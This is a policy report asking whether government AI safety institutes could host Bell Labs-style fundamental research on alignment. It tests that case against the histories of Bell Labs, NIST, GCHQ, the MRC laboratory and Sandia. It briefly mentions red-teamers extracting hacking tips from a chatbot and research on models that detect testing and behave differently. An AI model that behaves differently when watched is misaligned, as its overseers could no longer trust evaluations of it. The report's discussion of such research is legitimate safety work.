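# Government AI safety institutes as homes for mission-directed fundamental research

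## The institutes, the Bell Labs comparison and the argument to be tested

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and study their risks. Britain and the United States created the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have since set up their own. The institutes became known for testing whether companies' new AI systems could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. A more ambitious idea is that these bodies, or older public laboratories, could also house the slow basic research that safe AI may require, much as Bell Labs, the laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, housed the research behind the transistor.

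### Alignment, frontier models and evaluations

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. It arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line. They adjust billions of numbers (parameters, or weights) in a mathematical function, called a model, until its outputs score well. A model can score well and still have learned habits that nobody wanted. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute described the aim of alignment research as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. It added that methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones.

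Misuse is a separate problem. When someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, the bad intention is the user's, and the usual remedy is a better safeguard. The institutes do a great deal of work on misuse, which readers of their publications can easily mistake for alignment research.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes quickly. The AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks and found that two recent open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify) performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A few companies own the closed models and decide how much of them outsiders can see.

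An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To test what models can do, British testers use a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a simple test of behaviour. Staff collected requests for help with crimes, reworded them to make a large set, gave them to various models, and had another language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. To test safeguards, a "red team" plays the attacker. The British red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, The New York Times reported in May 2026.

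### Mission-directed fundamental research

Those tests differ from the work people remember Bell Labs for, which was mission-directed fundamental research. Such research seeks general understanding, on questions chosen because a practical goal depends on them.

*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute dated May 2025, provides a current example. One proposal for training honest AI systems is debate, a game in which AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards winning, and the hope is that the best way to win is to answer honestly and accurately. Theory suggests that this can fail, because a dishonest debater can construct an argument in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem) that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. Researchers call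 this the obfuscated arguments problem. Whether new rules for the game can remove it is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. A solution would be a theorem that holds for any model meeting its assumptions, and the team wants it because a method of making AI safe depends on it.

Curiosity-driven research also seeks general understanding, but researchers don't choose their questions to serve an outside goal. A mathematician might study the gaps between prime numbers because the pattern is interesting. Product development serves an outside goal but doesn't seek general understanding. For example, when the British red team breaks a chatbot's safeguards and reports the flaw, the company's engineers try to patch that chatbot. Routine testing applies existing methods to a new object, as in the US institute's assessment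 of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

The line between testing and research matters a good deal for judging the institutes, but it is blurry. Staff at the British institute study whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Finding out why that happens would be fundamental research with an obvious practical use, while running the resulting check on next month's model would be routine testing. The same team might well do both and report them on the same web page.

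### Bell Labs

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century and paid for the laboratory out of that near-monopoly. Its physicists invented the transistor in 1947, and a year later Claude Shannon, one of its mathematicians, published the theory of information that underlies digital communication. Both advances were related to telephone problems. The network needed something sturdier than vacuum tubes to amplify and switch signals, and its engineers needed to know how much a noisy line could carry. In a July 2025 proposal in the *Emerging Technology* series of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy organisation, Jeff Tsao argues that corporate laboratories of this type were uniquely good at letting practical problems inspire fundamental discovery. Because these laboratories have disappeared, Tsao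 proposes rebuilding them as corporate laboratories, in a form called "Bell Labs X". Anyone who wants a government to do the job must also argue that the case for corporate laboratories carries over to government ones.

### The public bodies that might do it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest candidate on paper. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. In May 2026, the New York Times reported that it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government backing. AISI itself reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. It has permission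 to study leading models before their developers release them, but no regulatory power. Alignment is one of seven research areas it lists as examples of its work; the others include cyber misuse, safeguards and the influence of AI on people's opinions. Its own staff do some of this research, and it also gives grants to outside researchers, notably through the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million to which other governments, companies and charities contribute.

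Ministers also listen to AISI, which gives it influence but takes up staff time. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter it had sent him about the growing risks, and he offered its expertise to other countries. AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

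The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is smaller and has a narrower job. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, probably because of the order described in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). This report uses the more familiar "CAISI", and always means the American body, although Canada's institute has the same acronym. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assessments of foreign AI systems, and work on technical standards.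 It mentions "collaborative research" with industry, but fundamental work on alignment is not among the six tasks. CAISI also has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Its 2026 budget was about $10 million, according to The New York Times.

The same newspaper lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists South Korea, Germany and Italy among the members, but not China or India. Australia opened its centre only in 2026, after AISI's chief technology officer visited in 2025. The Canadian and Australian institutes also help fund the Alignment Project,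 so even a small institute can support fundamental research without employing the researchers.

National laboratories are a much older kind of institution. They are large, permanent and publicly funded, with a public mission. The best known belong to the US Department of Energy, among them Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which date from the project to build the atomic bomb. Most are contractor-operated, meaning the government owns and funds the laboratory while an outside organisation runs it with staff who are not civil servants. One proposal from FAS would have federal agencies set shared priorities in AI assurance and security, partly so that the national laboratories could do fundamental research on them. Another, FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, calls for a new laboratory within the Department of Commerce, alongside a stronger CAISI. Its case to the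 administration rests largely on exports, American leadership and foreign competition. The mission of a laboratory founded for those reasons would not necessarily be to make AI safe.

### The argument

Put together from what its various advocates have written, the case for a public Bell Labs of AI safety has five premises.

1. Certain conditions made Bell Labs productive: secure money, teams that mixed theorists with engineers, and distance from market competition, all in the service of a long-term mission.
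2. Alignment needs research of the kind that those conditions produce.
3. Companies, universities and charities supply the conditions poorly.
4. Public bodies can supply them.
5. Governments can repair the known weaknesses of public bodies, which are limited access to frontier models, civil-service hiring, and political change.

If all five hold, public bodies would make a good home for mission-directed fundamental research on alignment. They need not be the only home.

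The following sections test premises 1, 4 and 5 against the record up to December 2026. These premises can be tested because they concern budgets, staff, publications and statutes, which are documented. Premises 2 and 3 belong to larger disputes about AI and about who should pay for science, so the report presents them as their proponents do, without testing them.

AISI's alignment team gives the fullest statement of premise 2. The team thinks robust evidence that a human-level AI system is aligned would require advances in theory, experiment and engineering together: a theoretical argument that a training method works, data that support the argument, and enough engineering to make the method efficient. Each depends on the others, since a theoretical protocol is useless if nobody can run it efficiently. This is close to the Bell Labs recipe of putting theorists and engineers on one problem.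 Proponents can also point to AISI's letter of November 2026, which concluded that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter is stronger evidence that current techniques fall short than that any particular kind of research would fix them. The main doubt about premise 2 is that a laboratory designed to produce results over decades might do so after the decisive work is over, since the alignment team itself expects AI to do a large part of the work of aligning later AI.

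Sunak gave a popular version of premise 3 when he told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". That is an argument for outside inspection, and someone could accept it while leaving all the research to the companies. AI Security Institute researchers address research more directly. They argue that when nobody can see which problems matter most, people drift towards questions that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that the whole effort needs. Scattered university groups seem especially prone to this. Even OpenAI, a leading company, accepts part of the premise. When it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, it wrote that no single organisation can ensure that very advanced AI is safe, and that it wanted to support work outside the frontier companies. The main doubt is that the gap may be smaller than proponents suppose.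 OpenAI also reports investing heavily in its own alignment research, and Schmidt Sciences, the charity behind *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, already backs projects on questions as basic as the limits of giving models more computing time to answer.

Bell Labs' success is not enough to establish premise 1, because we cannot tell from one laboratory which of its features caused that success. AT&T might have owed its results to the people it hired, or to a period when there were many discoveries to be made in electronics. Government laboratories that had some of the same conditions but not others are therefore useful evidence on premises 1 and 4.

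Premise 4 depends partly on what an institute is for. AISI's founders designed it, in the AI Security Institute's own words, "like a startup in the government". That should help it move quickly and recruit good people, but it is an odd model for patient research. An institute with excellent researchers and a generous budget can still devote both to the most recently released models.

FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes one repair to premise 5, an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities and specialised staff. More funding could provide much of that. Other repairs may conflict with each other. An arm's-length body, with its own legal identity or board, should find it easier to keep its programme when ministers change. But AISI credits part of its strength to the authority of government, and companies might be slower to give a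 body further from the prime minister access to their unreleased models.

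## The conditions that Bell Labs gave its researchers

According to Premise 1, Bell Labs owed its results to secure funding, mixed teams and distance from market competition. There are still good records of how the laboratory worked, partly because regulators spent decades arguing over who should pay for it.

### How the money reached the laboratory

AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, which in the late 1970s had 23 local telephone companies, a long-distance division and a manufacturer, Western Electric. AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of Bell Labs. *Decision No. 90362* (1979), by the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, gives the clearest account of how the labs were funded, because it worked out how much of the research bill Californians should pay.

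1. The household paid its bill to Pacific Telephone, a regulated monopoly. The commission set Pacific's charges to cover its reasonable expenses plus a return on capital.
2. Pacific paid AT&T a fee under a "license contract". Until October 1974 the fee was 1% of Pacific's adjusted revenues. After that, AT&T charged each local company a share of the actual costs.
3. AT&T spent about 40% of the fees at Bell Labs, on research, early-stage ("fundamental") development and planning of the network. Bell Labs billed it $218 million for research and fundamental development in the year to April 1976.
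4. Pacific listed the fee among its expenses and recovered from its customers whatever part the commission judged reasonable.

The contracts got their name because they descended from agreements that licensed the first local companies to use Bell's patents, according to *Western Electric*, a description of the manufacturer and its place in the system.

Western Electric paid separately for the design of specific products, which took up about 45% of Bell Labs' effort in the late 1970s. Fundamental research therefore depended on income from telephone service, while product design depended on income from manufacturing. Pierce (1975), an engineer who worked under Kelly, thought this a great advantage in *Mervin Joe Kelly*, his memoir of the laboratory's best-known leader. Telephone income held fairly steady even through the Depression, whereas a manufacturer's revenue rises and falls with its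 markets. The Californian figures fit that view, as Pacific's share of Bell Labs' research bill rose every year from 1965 to 1975, from $6.5 million to $19.2 million.

Bell Labs was very large, but research was a small part of it. It started in 1925 with a budget of about $12 million. By the late 1940s it employed about 9,000 people, Jon Gertner, author of the history *The Idea Factory*, told NPR (2012). In the history *Memories*, Noll (2015), a former Bell Labs engineer, puts the staff at over 14,000 in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981. Only about 6% of them worked in the formal Research Area, the part of Bell Labs that people remember, which comes to roughly 850 people in 1965. Research took a larger share of the budget, about 12%, because some of it was done in the advanced development departments. The Bell System as a whole spent about 2.8% of its revenue on research and development in the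 mid-1960s, and about 0.3% on research alone.

### How Kelly organised the staff

Mervin Kelly, a physicist, became director of research in 1936 and president in 1951. He described the laboratory to the Royal Society in London in a 1950 lecture, which is the subject of Gertner's chapter "The Formula". According to *Mervin Kelly on Innovation* (2012), a reader's summary of that chapter, Kelly thought it essential to have able people from many disciplines in constant contact, hard practical problems, and the best tools with a stable source of money.

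In the passages Pierce quotes, Kelly divided technical work into three parts. The first, research and fundamental development, had no schedule and was meant to build up a reservoir of new knowledge, materials and methods. The second, systems engineering, had about a tenth of the scientific and technical staff. It studied the telephone network, chose which new systems to build, and set their technical and economic aims. The third, specific development, designed those systems to a tight programme. Systems engineers came from research, development and telephone operations, so between them they knew what the science allowed and what the network needed.

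Scientists ran Bell Labs. By Kelly's count, it had had four presidents since 1925, all of whom had doctorates and had become known for their research. Kelly believed that only an expert in research could wisely set its programme, freedoms and salaries, and he wanted researchers to have the same freedoms as university scientists. A separate staff of non-scientists handled budgets, workshops and typing.

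The transistor came out of this arrangement. Kelly's background was in vacuum tubes, but he steered the laboratory into solid-state physics in search of better amplifiers, according to PBS's *Mervin Kelly*. William Shockley, one of the inventors, credited both Kelly's push for new telephone devices and new theories of how current flows through copper oxide. John Bardeen, a theorist, and Walter Brattain, an experimenter, shared the Nobel Prize with Shockley. Once the transistor worked, the laboratory set up a fundamental development group next to the researchers to learn how to design transistors for particular uses, so that the scientists could go back to research.

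Kelly insisted that basic research should have its own unit, shared at most with closely related applied research. He complained about large military projects that tried to save time by running exploratory research alongside scheduled development and were delayed as a result. For the Nike anti-aircraft missile, a systems study found a gap in radar knowledge, and researchers closed it before the project began. Theorists, experimenters and engineers met in the long hallways of the Murray Hill building in New Jersey, but the researchers did not work to the engineers' deadlines.

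### The three conditions, stated exactly

Funding is long and predictable when research managers can forecast their income several years ahead and that income doesn't depend on any single project's result. Bell Labs authorised its work in numbered "cases", and some cases stayed open for years or indefinitely. In the late 1930s, for example, its radio researchers began building experimental microwave devices and measuring how microwaves travel through the atmosphere. Some of their instruments went into wartime radar work and then into a transcontinental relay system. The research was still going in the 1970s, when researchers measured how rain weakens the signal, hoping to open new frequency bands for satellites.

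Bell Labs' funding was secure but conditional. AT&T's managers could refuse requests, and Kelly twice submitted his resignation because they had not adequately funded important work. He got the money both times. Regulators also set conditions. In 1930 the U.S. Supreme Court told a lower court to make specific findings on what AT&T's services to a local company cost and how much of that cost belonged in the local company's expenses. In California, a member of the Public Utilities Commission's staff reviewed 85 cases and classed $154 million of the $218 million as work on products that Western Electric should pay for. The commission thought that went too far. It let Pacific charge customers for half the cost of basic and applied research, reasoning that such work was as likely to help Western Electric's competitive products as the network. It had no power to stop Pacific from paying the rest,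 so that cost fell on shareholders, chiefly AT&T.

In a mixed team, theorists, experimenters and engineers from several disciplines work close enough to consult one another daily, and their managers have done research themselves. Employing all these professions is not enough, since an organisation could keep its theorists in one city and its engineers in another.

An owner insulated from competitors can wait for research results and publish them, because no rival can take its customers in the meantime. Tsao, who wants to rebuild such laboratories inside companies, argues that AT&T could give its discoveries away because it was a monopoly. Kenneth McKay, a Bell Labs executive, told the Californian commission that the laboratory published its basic research aggressively because the telephone companies gained from better equipment no matter who made it.

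Bell Labs did not insulate its researchers from its owner's business. Kelly let many of them go for years without concrete goals, on the grounds that most attempts at something new fail, as Gertner writes in a passage quoted by Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025). But he chose their fields based on what the telephone network lacked.

### Whether the conditions caused the results

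People study Bell Labs because it succeeded, which biases any list of causes drawn from it. General Electric and the Radio Corporation of America also paid for large laboratories, but neither matched the record that Gertner lists in The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026), which runs from the transistor and early lasers to the Unix operating system. Premise 1 predicts that these two companies would do worse, because they sold products in competitive markets and so had money but not insulation from competition. But we would see the same pattern if Bell Labs had simply hired better people.

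Recent versions of the argument have the same weakness. The Institute for Progress, a US policy organisation, attributes systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to deep infrastructure, interdisciplinary teams and stable long-term support. It does not count projects that had all three and failed. Its own plan for 25 new laboratories would renew at most 70% after seven years, and Tsao would drop the two or three least productive of ten after a decade. Advocates who write such rules evidently expect good conditions to produce uneven results.

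The supply of scientists is a serious rival explanation for Bell Labs' success. Robert Millikan and Albert Michelson, two Nobel laureates at the University of Chicago, trained a series of physicists who went straight into the Bell System, including Kelly and the laboratory's first president, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. The Second World War then gave a generation of physicists practical experience in radar and electronics. By 1982, about 3,300 staff had PhDs, according to the trade article *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*. In the foreword to Noll's history, Alfred MacRae, a former director at the laboratory, puts talented staff first among the reasons for its success, ahead of stable funding.

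The conditions at Bell Labs were part of what attracted good people, and the laboratory also trained some of its own. After the war, Kelly found that engineering graduates did not know enough physics and mathematics for current communications problems, so in 1948 he started a training programme, nicknamed "Kelly College" by staff. A laboratory without steady money would have struggled to do that. The evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the people from that of the conditions that attracted and trained them.

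Leadership may matter as much as either. Pierce, who admired Kelly's system, thought it depended on inspired management. He warned that under weak leaders, research easily drifts away from an organisation's purpose, and the rest of the organisation easily ignores it. If he was right, a government could copy the whole structure and still get a mediocre laboratory. But Kelly's leadership cannot explain all of Bell Labs' success, because Unix came a decade after he retired in 1959.

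The break-up of the Bell System on 1 January 1984, which ended the federal government's 1974 antitrust case, is the nearest thing to an experiment. Staff went either to a new AT&T Bell Laboratories or to Bell Communications Research, which the seven new regional telephone companies owned jointly. Most of the people and buildings stayed, but insulation from competitors largely disappeared, so research should have suffered if that insulation was essential.

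In a study for the National Science Foundation, Noll compared staff, budgets and patents before and after AT&T's break-up, and concluded that funding and staffing for research and development had at first held up well. Those totals could hide a shift from fundamental work to products, and Noll believes that the freedom to do long-term research became hard to preserve on its former scale. Further splits and sales followed from 1996.

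The later decline is hard to attribute to lost insulation alone. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Jon Gertner*, Gertner says competition had become inevitable by the 1970s, largely because of Bell Labs' own inventions, which AT&T had licensed cheaply or given away. By his account, the research helped destroy the monopoly that funded it, and the industry was changing well before 1984.

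I would not, in any case, take Bell Labs as a triumph of private enterprise over government.

Bell Labs was partly a public arrangement, in which telephone users in effect paid a small levy for research under government supervision. In 1971 the federal regulator was deciding what return the Bell companies could fairly earn, and was examining Western Electric's prices and the expenses the companies claimed (FCC 1971). The settlement of a 1949 antitrust suit had limited AT&T's lines of business (EBSCO). The New Republic described a dispute over whether AT&T was a business selling a service or a concessionaire working for its costs plus a fixed fee. AT&T also managed Sandia, a government weapons laboratory.

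This history supports premise 4, since it shows that first-rate research can coexist with public control of the money. But no legislature voted on the levy each year, and people inside AT&T decided how to spend it. A government laboratory would also be paid for by the public, but it might not have that distance from politics. The levy also lost some of its protection once it became conspicuous. Pacific's total payment to AT&T jumped by 57% in 1975, after the charge was changed from a share of revenue to actual costs, and the California commission had two accountants study the contract for two years.

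The record supports a modest version of premise 1. Steady money and a protected owner allowed about forty years of microwave measurements that a product team would have had little reason to fund. The record does not show that another laboratory with the same conditions would discover anything as important as the transistor.

### Two further conditions and a checklist

Popular accounts tend to leave out two other advantages. One was researchers' access to the system they were studying. Slashdot's *What Made Bell Labs So Successful?* quotes a Gertner essay saying that Arno Penzias, a Bell Labs Nobel laureate, thought the laboratory's luck began with a "problem-rich" environment. The problems came from the telephone network, which Bell Labs could inspect. Its engineers built computer models of the network from surveys of real connections and measurements reported by the local companies. In September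 1976 they investigated interference at a microwave station in Los Angeles and traced it to reflections, particularly from tall new buildings nearby. Earlier, the need to design telephone exchanges had led staff to take up computing before they had computers. *Computing Science Technical Report No. 99* describes a device made of desk calculators and moving belts, with clerks shifting counters on and off.

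Work on lasers for optical cables shows how access helped. The lasers used in trials in Chicago lasted 10,000 hours on average, far too little for general use. Basic researchers developed a way to measure how the devices aged, and found that a tiny defect in the crystal grew into a line that destroyed the laser. Further analysis traced the damage to elements migrating within the crystal. Applied researchers then devised a structure that avoided the problem, which raised the average life to a million hours. The Bell System wanted at least ten million, so the work continued.

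The other advantage was a user that adopted the results. Without one, a laboratory can make a discovery that nobody applies. Western Electric could manufacture a new device and the local companies could install it, all under one owner. In 1982 about 30% of Bell Labs' staff worked at Western Electric plants. Bell Labs' quality inspectors could stop Western Electric from shipping equipment that missed their standards.

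With these additions, the conditions to look for in a public body are as follows.

| Condition | Question to ask | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Long and predictable funding | Can research managers forecast their income several years ahead, whatever any one project finds? | A large budget that may vanish next year |
| Mixed teams | Do theorists, experimenters and engineers work side by side, under managers who have done research? | A payroll that includes all three but keeps them apart |
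| Insulation from competitors | Can the body wait for results, and publish them, without losing ground to a rival? | Isolation from the practical problem |
| Access to the system | Can researchers measure the real system, experiment on it and see its failures? | Descriptions supplied by its owner |
| A user who adopts the results | Does some organisation have both the means and a reason to apply what the researchers find? | An audience that reads the reports |

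## Government laboratories that have done fundamental science

Premise 4 is that public bodies can supply the conditions that made Bell Labs productive. The usual objection is that ministers want quick results and civil-service rules drive good scientists away. Four laboratories make a fair test of the premise because they have little in common: a standards agency, a secret intelligence service, a medical laboratory with five-year budgets, and a weapons laboratory that AT&T ran for the government for 44 years.

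### NIST and the atomic clock

NIST, the agency that now contains CAISI, maintains American measurement standards. Its physics laboratory has 470 federal scientists and 670 associates, according to the NIST brochure *Physical Measurement Laboratory*. Five people have won Nobel Prizes for work they did at the agency, four of them in physics.

William Phillips won the first of these, in 1997. The agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, hired him in 1978 to make precise electrical measurements, and his managers encouraged him to explore laser physics on the side. In *Views on Science Policy of the Nobel Laureates*, Phillips told a congressional committee that he began in his spare time with scrounged equipment. He wanted to build a better atomic clock by cooling a gas with laser light. Light pushes on the atoms that absorb it, so a suitably tuned beam can slow them, and slow atoms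 are easier to measure.

A manager at the Office of Naval Research liked the idea and gave Phillips money, because the military needed better clocks. By 1988 laser cooling was Phillips's only assignment. The atoms were slowing down as planned, but the details did not match the theory. His group spent about a year finding out why, and discovered that the atoms were far colder than anyone had thought possible. Theorists then explained this with a new cooling mechanism. By 1995 the group had reached temperatures more than a hundred times lower than the supposed limit, and official timekeeping later switched to laser-cooled clocks.

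This is a nearly pure example of mission-directed fundamental research. A practical goal led to a puzzle about light and matter, and solving it improved the clock. Phillips told the committee that he chose laser cooling because of the measurement mission, and that he would have pursued other goals at a university or an industrial laboratory.

His colleague John Hall worked from the late 1960s until he retired in 2004 towards one goal, a laser so stable that its frequency would be accurate to one hertz (one vibration per second). When he started, five million hertz was considered good. In *Views of Science Policy of the Nobel Laureates*, Hall credited the agency's trust in its scientists and a "diversity of support" from other agencies, which he won by stressing different aspects of the research to each. Twice, the agency assigned five to eight people for three or four years to measuring the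 frequency of light. The first effort, in 1972, helped to fix the value of the speed of light that now defines the metre. The eventual solution was the frequency comb, a pulsed laser whose evenly spaced frequencies work like the marks on a ruler. It depended on a special glass fibre from Bell Labs, and it brought Hall a share of the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Hall also described how the agency hired Eric Cornell. The vacancy was for a project in quantum optics, but Cornell wanted to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted but never produced in a gas. Hiring him delayed the official project, but nobody complained. He won a Nobel Prize for the condensate in 2001.

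Both men were praising their employer to the legislators who funded it, and a less successful colleague might have described the place differently. But they were federal employees, and their dates and job histories are hard to dispute. Phillips stayed although other institutions offered him more money, and he gave his colleagues as the main reason. Federal employment did not rule out first-rate fundamental research, even in the agency where CAISI now sits. Scale is a bigger difference between the agency's laboratories and CAISI. The laboratories in Boulder, Colorado, alone had an annual budget of about $100 million in the early 2010s, according to NIST, ten times what CAISI had in 2026. A physicist could also start on laser cooling with borrowed parts, but researchers cannot get a frontier model that way.

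### GCHQ and the cost of secrecy

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, also protects the government's own communications. In the 1960s its greatest difficulty was key distribution. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which a courier had to carry between them. Couriers were expensive and could sell the keys. GCHQ asked James Ellis, an eccentric and widely read member of its staff, to study the problem, according to The Sunday Telegraph's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*.

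According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), Ellis took his inspiration from a wartime idea at Bell Labs. A researcher there had suggested that the person receiving a telephone call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise and the sender would need no secret. In 1969 Ellis worked out that written messages could also be protected without the sender needing a secret. The receiver would publish something like an open padlock, which anyone could snap shut on a message, and would keep the only key.

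James Ellis could not find the mathematics that would let two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, two young mathematicians at GCHQ, each found a method within an hour of hearing about the problem, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson by 1974. In Williamson's method, both sides use a published prime number p and a published base g. One side picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other picks b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power and divides by p, which leaves both with the remainder for g^(ab). With p = 17, g = 3, a = 5 and b = 7, they send each other 5 and 11, and both end up with 10. An eavesdropper who sees the 5 and the 11 has to work backwards to a or b. This is easy when p is 17, but nobody knew how to do it quickly for a prime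 hundreds of digits long.

GCHQ classified all of it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same idea, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon published a version of Cocks's method. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an account by Bomgardner, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that an NSA official recorded in October 1976 that the secret was out. GCHQ still kept quiet. It was about to reveal the work in 1987 when a retired intelligence officer published his memoirs, *Spycatcher*, and the embarrassment made officials cautious again. Cocks announced the work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

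By then the published versions protected commerce on the internet, to which the secret ones had contributed nothing. Secrecy also seems to have limited what the discoverers saw in their own idea. Schneier argues that GCHQ never understood its significance, because soldiers take keys and orders from a chain of command and rarely need to deal securely with strangers. He also says that the British did not connect it with key management, which goes too far if key distribution was the problem GCHQ had set Ellis. He is more convincing on digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. The British did not think of them, and Diffie and Hellman introduced them in 1976. The first military device to use public-key cryptography came only in the 1980s.

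Ellis himself defended the secrecy, writing in 1987 that cryptography is most valuable when possible enemies know least about it. An NSA mathematician had worried in 1979 that public knowledge would erode the agencies' technical advantage. Some findings of an AI safety institute, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, call for the same caution. But a better alignment method does good when the companies that train models adopt it, so an institute that classified it would repeat GCHQ's experience.

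### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for British medical research, opened its Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge in 1962. The laboratory studies how life works at the level of molecules, aiming to solve problems in human health. Its scientists developed methods for reading DNA and working out the shapes of proteins, and their work has won 12 Nobel prizes, according to the laboratory's *About the Laboratory of Molecular Biology*.

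When Pelham (2013) described the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in *Building for the future*, over 80% of its money came from the MRC in five-year blocks. Pelham, then its director, thought this might be the most important difference between the laboratory and a university department. The block for 2012 to 2017 was almost £170 million, or about £34 million a year. Groups had no rigid budgets, so managers could move money to whatever the science needed, and most equipment was shared. Because the MRC judged the laboratory as a whole, each scientist had a reason to want the others to do well.

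The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology now has about 55 small groups. New group leaders have six years to prove themselves, and those who succeed get open-ended posts, with an outside review every seven years. Group leaders do not have to teach or raise grant money, according to the laboratory's *Group Leaders*. Venki Ramakrishnan moved there from the United States because he thought he needed that security to work out the structure of the ribosome, the machine in the cell that builds proteins. He shared a Nobel Prize for that work in 2009.

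Kelly chose his researchers' fields, whereas Pelham says the Cambridge laboratory hires the brightest people it can find and lets them decide what to do. Senior scientists do steer a little. In the 1980s Fred Sanger, who ran one of the divisions, suggested that Greg Winter would fit in better if he applied his new protein-engineering methods to antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter then made mouse antibodies similar enough to human ones to use as medicines, which changed the treatment of many diseases.

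Although its funding was secure, the laboratory reviewed projects every five years and could end them, according to King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024). It judged success partly by whether other groups in the building adopted a team's tools, and it set no strict publication targets for tenure. Luka Gebel and two colleagues based these findings on the laboratory's archive and interviews with its managers. They studied only this one successful laboratory.

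For AI safety, the terms of funding matter more than the amount. AISI already receives more each year than the Cambridge laboratory's core grant, even after adjusting for inflation. But the laboratory's funder was willing to wait through several five-year reviews for results such as a molecular structure or an antibody, and a new institute would have to secure a similarly patient funder.

### Sandia and the contractor-operated laboratory

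Sandia, in New Mexico, began in 1945 as the division of Los Alamos that assembled atomic bombs and worked on their non-nuclear parts. The University of California managed Los Alamos, and its regents did not think a university should make weapons in peacetime. Kelly studied the problem at the government's request, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, chose AT&T to run Sandia. In May 1949 President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, asking him to accept the job.

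Wilson found it ironic that the Justice Department was suing to break up the very combination of laboratory and factory that made AT&T suitable. According to *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), Sandia's own history of the contract, he accepted but insisted that AT&T take no profit or fee.

Sandia is the clearest example of a contractor-operated laboratory. The government owned the buildings and furniture, and Sandia Corporation, a subsidiary of Western Electric, existed only to run the laboratory. The corporation's entire capital was $1,000, which it put into savings bonds. It still owned nothing else in 1979.

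Sandia Corporation employed the staff, so they were not civil servants. Few came from AT&T, which had lent 14 of the 1,742 people there in November 1949 and had 13 of the 8,200 there in 1987. But these few held many of the top jobs, including the presidency.

The government set the programme, as the Energy Department still does at its science laboratories, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The department sets research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, and the contractor handles daily operations. At least every five years, the department reviews whether it still needs each laboratory.

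The model frees a laboratory from civil-service hiring, partly because its designers in the Second World War wanted to recruit the best scientists quickly. At Sandia it also removed much of the haggling over money. The Commission's General James McCormack wanted to pay AT&T a fee so that he could make it pay for blunders. Fred Lack of Western Electric argued that, in exchange for no fee, AT&T should be free to follow "good industrial practice" without a detailed list of permitted costs. The government accepted Lack's position, reimbursing everything unless a senior officer of the corporation acted in bad faith, and took on the liability for accidents.

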